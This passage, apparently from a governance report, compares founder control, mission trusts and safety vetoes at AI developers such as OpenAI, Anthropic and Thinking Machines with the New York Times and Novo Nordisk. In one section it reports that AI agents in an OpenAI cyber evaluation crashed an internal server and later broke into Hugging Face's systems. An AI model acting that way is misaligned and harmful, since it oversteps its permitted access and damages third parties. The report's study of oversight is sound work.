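Founder control lets a company act quickly and plan for the long term, which Webull gives as the main advantage of Musk's position. A founder with a secure majority can spend years on research that earns nothing. This is useful in an industry that needs so much outside money, because investors who gain control of a board may prefer an early sale, as they did at Trados.

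The argument can extend to safety, since a cautious founder who controls the board might be a better safeguard than a divided board. If Musk or Murati decided a model was too dangerous to release, impatient investors could not outvote them.

But the same founder could release a model that every other director considered dangerous. A founder who is protected from investors can still want growth. Musk's billion restricted shares vest in stages tied to market values from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, although none vest unless the Mars colony is also established. A founder may also be wrong about a technical risk, and colleagues are less likely to object when they know they can't win the vote.

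In June 2026, Murati argued that AI has too few structural checks, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026). Her argument seems inconsistent with the reported rules of her own board, unless she was thinking mainly of checks from outside the company.

The objection to founder control is stronger for AI than for most products, because a mistake might harm people who never bought a share or used the product. These charters provide no way to respond if the founder's judgment fails. If a mission body could veto the most dangerous releases, the founder would still be free to run the rest of the business.

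### Who outside can still push back

Many employees have left Thinking Machines. In January 2026 Murati told a staff meeting that she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the technology chief, for poor performance and talking to competitors. Two researchers resigned by Slack message during the meeting, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that a group of key employees was returning to OpenAI. Стаценко (2026) reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left by November, some of them for Meta.

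Investors can also refuse to invest. The departures put a planned funding round at a $50 billion valuation in doubt. By September, Thinking Machines was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. The chipmaker Nvidia would supply about half of a $5 billion to $6 billion round, according to Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026). An investor that large could demand conditions even if its directors could never win a vote. In November the company was still preparing the round.

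Staff and investors can put real pressure on a founder, but they may punish too much caution as readily as recklessness. The researchers who left went to competitors. Investors were also still discussing valuing Thinking Machines at more than three times its earlier $12 billion valuation, so the turmoil had not left Murati desperate.

SpaceX is less exposed to this kind of pressure because it raised about $86 billion in its offering. Its shareholders also have little recourse in court. To sue on the company's behalf, they must together hold 3% of its shares, which would have cost about $53 billion at the offering price. Shareholders of a listed Delaware PBC need only $2 million worth of shares to sue over the balancing duty. Under SpaceX's bylaws, internal disputes go to Texas's business court or, failing that, to private arbitration, and class actions are barred unless the company agrees.

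Public authorities have more power over Musk. In 2018 he settled a case with the federal securities regulator over his posts about taking Tesla private. He paid a $20 million penalty and gave up Tesla's chair for three years. In March 2026 a jury found him liable for two statements about his purchase of Twitter, and he has challenged the verdict. But both cases were about what he told investors, and a securities regulator has no general authority to stop an unsafe model.

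The US government has leverage as a customer too. It buys launches, satellites and AI products from SpaceX, and it can cancel contracts, bar the company from new ones or revoke security clearances. These powers could make Musk reconsider a decision that no director could block. But the government also depends on SpaceX's rockets, and officials might use their leverage for purposes unrelated to safety.

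A merger with Tesla would also give Tesla's shareholders a say. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reported that both boards had formed committees to study one. SpaceX's members are Botha and Glein, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX和特斯拉委派五名董事负责合并谈判*, and Musk has enough votes to remove either of them from the board. A deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, and the terms were still unsettled in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Musk owned about 20% of Tesla in November 2025. If he still had that stake and all his shares counted, he would need the support of about three eighths of the remaining shares.

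Tesla's other shareholders could therefore block the deal if enough of them objected, although legal experts cited in The Business Times' *Elon Musk’s next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026) thought dissenters could do little. If SpaceX paid for Tesla with new Class A shares, Musk's 82.3% of the general vote could fall, but his Class B shares would still let him elect a majority of the board.

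## Two older cases: The New York Times and Novo Nordisk

Anthropic's Trust made its first appointment in 2024, and the OpenAI Foundation has held its special shares only since 2025. Two companies outside AI have used comparable arrangements for decades. A family trust elects most of the directors of The New York Times Company, and a charitable foundation can outvote all other shareholders combined at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Investors challenged the Times in 2007 and 2008, and Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced most of the drugmaker's board in 2025.

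### Nine seats for the family, four for the public

The Times has two classes of stock. Public investors own most of Class A, whose holders elect 30% of the board, rounded up to a whole number, according to The New York Times Company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026). Class B holders elect the rest. The board currently has 13 directors, so Class A holders elect four and Class B holders elect nine.

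The New York Times Company has 780,724 Class B shares, less than 0.5% of its total shares. The Ochs-Sulzberger family trust holds 94.6% of them. Including its Class A shares, the trust owns about 1.3% of the company, but it elects 69% of the directors.

The trust's main purpose is to protect the newspaper's editorial independence and integrity. The trustees must vote against any deal that would take control of the paper away from them, unless they decide that the deal would serve that purpose better. Under a 1986 agreement, family members must convert their Class B shares to Class A before a merger, so they receive the same price as other shareholders rather than a premium for control.

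The family trust has eight trustees, and six must agree before it can act. Four also sit on the company's board, including A.G. Sulzberger, its chair and the newspaper's publisher. These four need the support of at least two trustees without board seats to choose the Class B directors, while the shared directors at the OpenAI Foundation need nobody else's support.

Class A holders have little say beyond their four seats. They vote on the choice of auditor, but only Class B holders vote on executive pay, which they approved in April 2026 by 754,431 votes to none (The New York Times Company, 2026). However, the company's rotation policy requires every independent director to stand for election by Class A, the public shareholders, at least once every three years.

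### What investors won in 2007 and 2008

In 2007 a fund manager at Morgan Stanley, which owned about 7% of the Times, campaigned against the two-class structure. Holders of about 42% of the Class A votes withheld support from the directors up for election. The directors kept their seats because they had no opponents, and Morgan Stanley sold its stake that autumn.

In 2008, two investment firms, Harbinger Capital Partners and Firebrand Partners, built a stake of about 19% in The New York Times Company and nominated their own candidates for all four Class A seats. The company settled before the vote by enlarging the board from 13 to 15 and giving two seats to the investors' candidates, Scott Galloway and James Kohlberg. On a board of 15, Class A elects five directors and Class B ten, so the family kept control of two thirds of the seats.

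The protest vote had no direct effect, but rival candidates won seats because they had a realistic chance of beating the company's nominees. Investors could use the same tactic at the Times today, but not at Anthropic, where the founders' special share would outvote them. The Times's system therefore lets outsiders join the board without taking it over. The family trust has never had to share control, though, so the episode provides little evidence of how it would respond if investors could threaten its majority.

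### How a foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, through its investment company, owns 28.1% of Novo Nordisk's shares and has 77.3% of the votes, according to Novo Holdings. No seats are reserved for other shareholders. Employees elect four directors and shareholders elect eight, but the foundation has enough votes to choose all eight. If the Times's 30% rule applied to those eight seats, public investors would fill three of them.

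But the foundation cannot rewrite the company's rules alone. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* explains that an amendment needs two thirds of the votes cast and two thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. If every share were represented, the foundation would need support from the holders of about 54% of the shares it does not own.

For years the foundation described its role as "arm's length", as Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen note. That changed as Novo Nordisk lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. The board dismissed the chief executive in May 2025, after initial disagreement with the foundation, and Mike Doustdar took over that summer. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, thought the board had been too slow to notice changes in the American market, according to BioSpace.

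They then disagreed about how much to change the board. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on October 21 that the directors wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a much larger change. The chair, Helge Lund, and six independent directors said they would leave. Lund later told shareholders that the two sides had also failed to agree on "governance principles", according to Gronholt-Pedersen (2025).

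Shareholders met on November 14 and elected Sørensen as chair, along with three other new directors. He remained chair of the foundation.

| Date | Elected by shareholders | Elected by employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 14, 2025 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| After November 14, 2025 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| After March 26, 2026 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

For four months, the shareholders' directors outnumbered the employees' by five to four. If one of the five had sided with the employees, the foundation's side would have lost the vote. The margin was this narrow partly because a nominee, Mikael Dolsten, withdrew, and the foundation left the search for more directors to the new board, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). Three more directors joined in March, when shareholders also re-elected Sørensen (Novo Nordisk, 2026).

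### How investors reacted

Novo Nordisk's shares fell about 5% in the days after the announcement. They had already lost most of their value since peaking in 2024, so investors had reasons to dislike the old board too. Markus Manns, a fund manager at Union Investment, told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that shareholders might temporarily accept weaker governance after the company's strategic mistakes.

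Others objected. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason, according to Reuters (2025). California's teachers' pension fund planned to vote against the changes (Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup*, 2025). The Danish Shareholders' Association wanted an independent chair within 18 months. None of them could change the result, because the minority shareholders together had less than 23% of the votes.

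Many of the complaints were about Sørensen chairing both the foundation and the company. A foundation's chair normally judges the company's board from outside, but Sørensen would now be judging his own work. He told investors that the foundation did not want this arrangement long term, and he planned to stay two or three years while he found a successor. At OpenAI, Bret Taylor also chairs both boards, but there the overlap is a permanent part of the design.

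Majken Schultz, who chairs the foundation that controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg, said she would never do what Sørensen did, and that the affair had confirmed her foundation's choice to go in the opposite direction (Kongskov, 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, warned that the affair could damage international investors' view of foundation-owned listed companies.

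### What research on foundation-owned companies has found

Denmark has enough of these companies to study statistically. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish companies owned by foundations with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012, excluding financial firms and very small companies.

The largest difference was in survival. They estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less and, in normal times, lost fewer senior managers. The table shows the differences after adjusting for company size, industry and other factors. A "loss" means an operating loss in the previous year.

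| At foundation-owned companies | Compared with all others | Compared with other large companies | Compared with family companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers leaving per year, no loss | 0.07 fewer | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer |
| Managers leaving per year, after a loss | 0.02 more | 0.02 fewer | 0.07 more |
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |

Foundations thus seem to be patient owners until a company loses money. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that family owners find it harder to replace themselves or their relatives. Among large companies, the change after a loss was too small to be statistically significant. The data also do not show whether managers resigned or were dismissed, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often foundations dismiss managers.

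A company can survive for a long time without high profits, and the 2018 study did not test whether patience led to higher profits. Economic theory gives reasons to doubt that foundation-owned companies perform well, because a foundation's board often elects itself and nobody outside can replace it if it tolerates poor management. Earlier studies nevertheless found that these companies performed about as well as others on average, or slightly better. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from several European countries and the United States, concludes that the model is financially sustainable but depends on good governance.

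Selection effects make all these results hard to interpret. Founders choose foundation ownership when they think it suits their company, so a company's caution and stability may lead to foundation ownership rather than result from it. They also often wait until the company is mature, perhaps 30 years old, before giving it to a foundation. Companies that fail before then never join the foundation-owned group, which makes that group's survival rate look better.

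Thomsen and colleagues checked this by looking only at companies that had reached age 30. By 60, about 80% of the ordinary companies had disappeared, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. The age cutoff reduces the distortion from early failures, but founders may still have given foundations the healthiest of the older companies. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in a later *Corrigendum* that nine foundations, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, helped pay for the research, though the grants guaranteed the researchers' scientific freedom.

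### What carries over to AI developers

Both older cases show that a mission body can keep control of a large listed company while owning a minority of it, even when important investors object. Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation have similar powers over their companies' boards, but they differ greatly in what they own.

| Body | Share of the company's stock | Directors it can choose |
|---|---|---|
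| Ochs-Sulzberger family trust | 1.3% | 9 of 13 |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 28.1% | All 8 elected by shareholders |
| Anthropic's Trust | None | 4 of 7 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% at the 2025 restructuring | All 9 |

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to demand a faster response to a competitor. An HSBC analyst compared it to an activist investor, a shareholder who pushes management to improve returns. The demand was consistent with the foundation's purposes, which include providing a stable basis for the company's business. The foundation's grants also depend partly on the group's financial results. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar incentive because most of its wealth is in OpenAI. Anthropic's Trust has no such incentive, so Novo Nordisk's experience is a poor guide to when the Trust would intervene.

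For the same reason, we can learn little about safety from the Danish research. Thomsen and colleagues excluded foundations that treated business as secondary to charitable work, and the foundations they studied usually put the company's preservation first. An AI mission body might have to accept lower revenue, or even let a competitor take the lead, to avoid releasing a dangerous model. A foundation that is good at preserving a company may be bad at making those sacrifices.

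Novo Nordisk's foundation also has investments worth 238 billion Danish kroner, or roughly $37 billion, besides its stakes in Novo Nordisk and another company, Novonesis. It could keep making grants for years if the drugmaker's dividends fell, which should make it easier to accept short-term losses. The OpenAI Foundation would find it harder to ignore a fall in OpenAI's value.

Staff matter too. The foundation's investment company had 235 employees in 2025, according to Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025*. Many of them presumably manage other investments, but the foundation can still get advice on Novo Nordisk from people who don't work for Novo Nordisk. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable organization to advise them, and most have demanding careers elsewhere. In October 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national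 security think tank, according to Lichtenberg. Even a few technical experts who worked only for an AI mission body could help it question what executives say about a model.

Thomsen and colleagues point out that foundation ownership also suits companies that can fund most of their growth from profits. The leading AI developers still rely on outside money, which gives investors more power over them. Their employees probably have more power too. Novo Nordisk's foundation had the chief executive on its side, unlike the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Even if Doustdar and his senior colleagues had threatened to leave, they could not have taken the company's factories or drug patents with them.

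Speed is the hardest problem to solve by copying either company. Novo Nordisk's shareholders voted 24 days after the announcement, which is fast for a listed company. But the dispute had been building for months, and the foundation still could not fill every empty seat. A vote that takes weeks is too slow to stop an imminent model release, even if it can correct a failing sales strategy.

Schultz's approach at Carlsberg may be more useful here. She wants the company to understand any "red lines" the foundation has, and the right advisers to be ready before a crisis. An AI mission body could likewise tell directors in advance which decisions they would lose their seats over, and keep a list of people willing to replace them.

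## A majority of seats compared with a right of veto

Majken Schultz wants Carlsberg's foundation to explain its "red lines". These are only warnings, because directors who cross one may lose their seats but can still make the decision. A mission body can turn a red line into a reserved veto, which lets it block a listed kind of decision without needing a majority of the board.

With a majority of seats, a mission body's directors can replace the chief executive, change the budget, pay for more safety research or cancel a project. They can also respond to problems that the charter's drafters did not foresee. A right of veto only lets its holder block specified decisions, but the holder can use it even if every director disagrees. It also lets the holder intervene on one issue without taking over the company.

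The OpenAI Foundation has both powers. Anthropic's Trust relies mainly on its right to fill four of seven seats.

### OpenAI's power to halt a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI Group to reduce a model's risks, and can halt its release. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, it can do so even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Without that provision, the executives who write the thresholds would also decide when the committee could object.

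The committee has more than an ordinary veto, because it can demand better safeguards as well as refuse permission. But it cannot dismiss an executive who keeps bringing it unsafe models.

The memorandum required OpenAI Group and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders don't know how many members must agree to a halt. The memorandum requires only the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, to stay off OpenAI Group's board. If the committee decides by majority, members who also sit on the company's board could outvote him.

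Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. This is the best public evidence that a safety veto can work at a leading AI developer. Not For Private Gain notes, however, that the public lacks details of when and why the committee used its powers. A company can easily accept a delay of a week or two, but a long halt that let a competitor take the lead would be a much harder test.

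### What directors may consider

OpenAI Group's charter also requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". By contrast, the directors of an ordinary PBC could decide that a large profit justified a small risk to the public.

The rule applies to every director, regardless of who elected them. It also helps a cautious director answer investors who complain about lost revenue.

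However, OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity can be interpreted in many ways. A director could claim that an early release serves the mission because it pays for research or keeps OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival. The rule may therefore change how directors justify a release more often than it changes their decision. In 2025 Not For Private Gain expressed hope that the attorneys general would require the committee to record its reasons for important decisions. That would make it harder to invent a mission-based reason afterward.

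The rule's scope is also unclear because OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. The coalition has asked, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

### The critics' review of September 2026

Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments to the attorneys general. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting eight more, often because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three "potentially noncompliant" and found no outright breach. The table gives its ratings for the commitments that matter most to the Foundation's vetoes.

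| Commitment | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The committee can halt a release | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| The committee has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract |
| The Foundation must approve certain company actions | Presumed compliant | No sign that the company acted without approval |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
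| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff dedicated to oversight |

The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing models internally, so a veto used only at release would have come too late. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The agents later broke into Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems.

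I think the coalition's rating on the mission-only rule goes a little beyond its evidence. The rule governs what directors consider, but employees apparently made these decisions. A bad decision also doesn't prove that anyone put profit first. The coalition's complaint about staff is stronger. The committee's formal authority covers model development as well as release, but part-time directors can't stop a dangerous test they don't know about.

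The review includes no reply from OpenAI. The company had already announced on August 18 that it would add safeguards, update its safety framework and slow its model training in the meantime. It had also assigned the committee to oversee the investigation. Paul Christiano's appointment later met the review's demand for a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board. Outsiders have a harder time resolving the questions about the committee's contract and staff because the documents are private.

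### Anthropic's right to notice

According to loops, the charter in force in October 2026 required Anthropic to notify its Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of Anthropic's shares changed hands. Either could put powerful AI under someone else's control.

Notice gives the trustees time to alert their directors, who can then try to block the transfer, but notice alone does not stop it. The right to notice is therefore most useful when the Trust has filled its seats. In early 2025, the trustees had appointed only one of Anthropic's four directors, so they would have had to elect more before their appointees could block a dangerous transfer.

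Both triggers concern a transfer of control. Anthropic could release a model to millions of customers without transferring the model itself, so the Trust would have to rely on its directors to tell it about most release decisions. A right to early warning about failed safety tests would also be useful, and would not take any decision away from the board.

### What investors can usually block

Venture investors have used vetoes for decades, usually to protect their money. Under the NVCA's model charter, a startup needs the consent of its preferred stockholders for certain actions, including selling or closing the company, issuing stock with an equal or better claim on its assets, and changing the size of the board. The NVCA's model investors' rights agreement has a second list of actions, which need approval from directors the investors chose. It can cover large debts, deals with insiders,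 the hiring and firing of executives, and the sale or licensing of important technology. Each company negotiates its own version.

These vetoes let investors protect themselves while founders hold a majority of the board. They can also weaken a mission body that holds a majority. If investors can block the dismissal of an executive, the mission body's directors need the investors' approval to replace a reckless chief executive, even if they have enough votes.

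Investors' vetoes can also help safety by accident. An investor protecting the value of a company's technology might block a license that would also have spread a dangerous model. But investors have no reason to block a profitable release just because the public would bear most of the risk.

Anthropic's old 61% rule was a weaker form of investor veto, and it ended before the company went public. Vetoes attached to preferred stock normally end at a public offering, when that stock converts. A mission body can keep its veto after an offering by attaching it to stock that does not convert.

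### How far a contract can bind a board

Under Delaware law, the board manages the company unless the charter provides otherwise, so a veto is riskier in a separate contract than in the charter. By signing such a contract, directors may have given up decisions that the law expects them to make.

Moelis & Company's contract with its founder, Kenneth Moelis, required his consent to 18 kinds of decision, including large borrowings, dividends, the choice of senior officers and the annual budget. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery struck down these vetoes. He first asked whether the contract was about the company's internal government or was an ordinary business deal, such as a loan in which a bank lawfully forbids the borrower to take on more debt. He then asked whether it substantially limited the directors' freedom to use their own judgment. The contract failed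 because it covered almost every important board decision. Laster let the founder keep a right to name candidates for the board, and noted that the company could have given him most of the vetoes through a special share in its charter.

The decision alarmed lawyers because many companies had similar contracts. Delaware's legislature responded with section 122(18) of its corporation law, which took effect on August 1, 2024. The section lets a company promise a current or future stockholder not to take certain actions, or not to take them without someone's approval. The company must receive something in return, and the contract cannot include terms that would be illegal in a charter. Stockholders can still sue directors for acting disloyally in agreeing to such a contract.

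The new law did not apply to lawsuits already under way. In July 2024 Laster ruled against the software company N-able, whose charter made the board's power subject to a private stockholder agreement. He held that a charter cannot adopt a private contract's vetoes just by referring to the contract. The Delaware Supreme Court's reversal of the Moelis decision in January 2026 makes old contracts safer. But the court reversed because the pension fund had waited too long to sue, so a prompt challenge could still succeed against a contract that the 2024 law does not cover.

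OpenAI's safety contract is probably valid, because it dates from after the new law and the Foundation is a stockholder. The mission-only rule is in the charter, which is the safer place for it. A stockholder might argue that a charter cannot remove the balancing duty that Delaware law imposes on PBCs, but the attorneys general evidently thought the rule was valid when they required it.

Enforcing the contract could be harder. If OpenAI Group released a model without the committee's approval, the Foundation would normally have to decide whether to sue, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The two organizations could also agree to amend the contract. OpenAI must promptly send any material amendment to the attorney general and give notice before it materially changes the committee's authority. That makes a quiet repeal difficult, but the attorney general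 would still have to decide to act.

### One offer under three designs

To compare a majority of seats with a veto, suppose that Alder, the invented company, now develops advanced AI and has seven directors. Investors own 70% of its shares, and founders and staff own 30%. A competitor offers a high price for the company. The investors, founders and chief executive want to accept, but the mission trust fears that the buyer would abandon Alder's safety tests.

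Under the first design, the trust elects four directors, the investors two and the founders one. Under the second, the investors elect four directors, the founders three and the trust none. However, Alder cannot sell itself without the trust's written consent. Under the third, the trust has both the four seats and the veto.

In an ordinary Delaware merger, the board must approve the agreement, and then holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. Alder's investors can win the stockholder vote alone. Under all three designs, a sale therefore needs the consent of both the trust and the investors. The trust and the investors each score one half on the voting index, and the founders score zero.

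The designs differ much more when something goes wrong, or when the trust wants to do more than refuse.

| Situation | Four of seven seats | Veto, no seats | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the trust's directors oppose the sale | Board rejects it, 4 to 3 | Trust refuses consent | Board rejects it |
| One of the trust's directors supports the sale | Board approves it, 4 to 3 | Trust refuses consent | Board approves it, but the trust refuses consent |
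| One of the trust's seats is empty, and the chief executive breaks ties | Board approves it | Trust refuses consent | Board approves it, but the trust refuses consent |
| The trust prefers another buyer | Board can negotiate, but investors can reject the deal | Trust can only suggest it | Board can negotiate, but investors can reject the deal |
| The trust wants a new chief executive | Board can appoint one | Trust cannot act | Board can appoint one |

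The veto is most useful in the second and third rows, where one disloyal director or one empty seat would otherwise determine the company's future.

If the trust elects four directors, they should also hear about the offer early. They can then ask for an independent valuation, look for other buyers or demand that the safety tests continue, without refusing to sell. If the trust has only a veto, Alder's executives could negotiate for months before asking for its consent. By then the staff might be counting on the money, and the trust would be under pressure to approve.

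OpenAI's rules deal with part of this problem. The company needs the Foundation's written approval before it signs an agreement to sell itself, so executives can't present a signed contract and ask only for permission to complete it. The Foundation must also give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice, which would delay a sale further.

At Anthropic, the Trust would have to stop a sale through its directors' votes on the board. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust's Class T stock does not vote on matters submitted to stockholders generally. If the Trust's directors approved a merger, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote would normally be enough to pass or defeat it.

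### Refusing a high price

A mission body's directors may worry that stockholders will sue them if they reject a generous offer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. He may overstate the law, since a Delaware court let the directors of the gas company Airgas resist a large takeover bid in 2011. But once the board of an ordinary company decides to sell, it generally has to seek the best price available.

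In July 2026, the Court of Chancery concluded that that duty does not apply to a PBC. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. Two lenders that owned about a quarter of its common stock offered new financing on terms that could raise their stake to 85%. Other stockholders sued, partly because they thought the directors had not searched hard enough for alternatives. The court dismissed the case. As Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains, the stockholders had complained only about their financial interests, one of the three interests a PBC's directors must balance.

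The ruling makes it safer for the Trust's directors to refuse a buyer for the sake of the mission. But the same freedom protected directors who accepted a deal that handed control to lenders. The ruling therefore helps whoever holds a majority of the board, whether or not they care about the mission. The court left open whether judges should examine a PBC's sale more closely than its other decisions.

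A stockholder with a veto generally has more legal freedom to block a sale than directors do. Directors must justify their decision as good for the company, while Delaware law generally lets stockholders vote against a sale for their own reasons. A trust with a stockholder veto could refuse a buyer simply because it did not trust the buyer with powerful AI.

### How each power wears down

A majority can fail because it depends on the directors who hold the seats. Directors may come to share the executives' view after years of working with them, or leave when the trust has nobody ready to replace them. Investors can also pressure a stubborn board by refusing to provide more money.

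A supermajority of stockholders may also be able to change the arrangement for Anthropic's Trust. Morley and colleagues call this power a "failsafe" and explain that the threshold rises over time because the need for commitment grows as the technology becomes more powerful. Before the Trust could elect a majority of the board, its trustees and Anthropic's directors could amend the arrangement together without asking stockholders. A mission body with only a few seats was therefore easier to change by private agreement.

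A veto is more likely than a majority of seats to fail because of its wording. Suppose Alder's trust can block a "sale of the company". The competitor could instead hire most of Alder's staff and license its models, leaving the legal company almost empty. Microsoft did something similar in March 2024, when it hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. A board controlled by the trust could refuse the license but could not stop employees from leaving. A trust with only the veto might not be able to stop either.

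OpenAI's list covers the sale of "material assets" as well as the sale of the whole company, which closes part of this gap but leaves room for dispute about which assets are material. It also covers changes to the Foundation's special rights "by way of merger or otherwise". This wording matters because Delaware courts have sometimes held that a class's right to vote on charter amendments does not apply when the same change is made through a merger.

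Executives can also leave a veto holder with no good alternative. If Alder borrows heavily and then runs short of cash, the trust may have to choose between a buyer it distrusts and bankruptcy. MPower was short of money when the two lenders made their offer. Directors with a majority could have limited the borrowing a year earlier, while a veto over sales would have been useless until the offer arrived.

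Having both powers reduces these risks only if different people can use them. The OpenAI Foundation elects the company's whole board and must also approve a sale, but mostly the same directors would make both decisions. The safety committee is somewhat more separate, but its approval right covers a sale only to the extent that the sale raises a safety or security issue.

### The best case for a majority

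Safety usually requires a company to do work such as hiring security engineers, building better tests and investigating strange behavior before it becomes serious. A mission body with only a veto can refuse to approve a release until the company does more, but it has to know what to ask for. Directors with a majority can choose a chief executive who would do this work without being asked.

A majority is most needed when a company's executives cannot be trusted. If they hide bad test results, the holder of a veto will approve releases that it should have stopped. A majority can dismiss the executives and order an investigation. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* makes a related argument for electing directors, which is that public benefit corporation status legally allows a board to weigh the public's interests but does not by itself make directors accountable to the public.

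A majority can also undo a mistake. If a model proves dangerous after its release, a veto over new releases may not help, but a majority of directors can order the company to withdraw the model.

### The best case for a veto

The holder of a veto has much less to decide than a board majority does. Kolter's committee can decide that a model needs more testing without having a plan for OpenAI's products, finances or next chief executive. It can spend its time on the few decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic, and technical experts can do that job without knowing how to run a large company.

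Founders and investors may also accept a veto more readily than a mission-body majority, since a veto leaves them in charge of everything else. At Thinking Machines, for example, a safety veto would limit Mira Murati's power to release a dangerous model without taking away her control of the company. A mission body with no money to offer might have a realistic chance of winning one.

Staff are also less likely to revolt against a delay. When OpenAI's nonprofit board used its majority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, almost every employee threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The safety committee has since requested two delays without any pushback. Those delays may have been minor, which would make the veto look better in this comparison than it should, but a company can accept a delay to one model much more easily than a new chief executive.

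I would therefore want a mission body to have a veto over the most dangerous releases even if it already had a majority of the board. The mission body should give that veto to people who do not sit on the company's board. It should also pay for them to have their own technical staff, and let them go to court without asking the directors whose decision they had blocked.

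## Which safety decisions reach the board, and how directors have used their seats

A veto or a majority of seats matters only if decisions reach the people who hold it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives normally decide whether to release a model, and directors can step in if they disagree. Each company's written safety policy sets out who assesses the risk and who decides.

### From test results to a release

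The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | Staff, who report to a Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names |
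| When the board hears | Promptly after the two approve a risk report | No set time |
| Who else must agree | The board and the Trust, in one special case | Nobody |
| Who can reverse the decision | No stated rule | The board |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy and approves releases. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and it doesn't specify who appoints the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer, requiring the officer's approval as well as the chief executive's is a weak check.

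After approving a risk report, the two must send it to the board and the Trust, along with their decision and the criticisms staff made of the draft. This is better than a summary written by executives because directors can see what the company's own experts objected to, although they see it only after the decision has been made.

Anthropic's directors may also receive a risk report long before or after a particular release, because the company publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each new model. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of the risks, but no rule requires the board to see that analysis first. Directors may well know about the risks earlier, since Dario and Daniela Amodei sit on the board and run the company, and the trustees receive regular briefings on training and test results.

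Delaware law gives the board authority over the company's executives, so it doesn't need a clause in the policy to reverse a release. If the Trust's four directors agreed, they could order Anthropic to withdraw a model, or require a board vote before every major release. But Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for such decisions to go to Anthropic's board.

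The board also has a safety and risk committee, but the policy gives it no separate role in a release. Risk reports go to the whole board and to the Trust. Directors could give the committee more power, since Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its authority to a committee. Control of a release could then depend on who sat on the committee, so a count of all seven board seats would be misleading.

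### When Anthropic's Trust must agree

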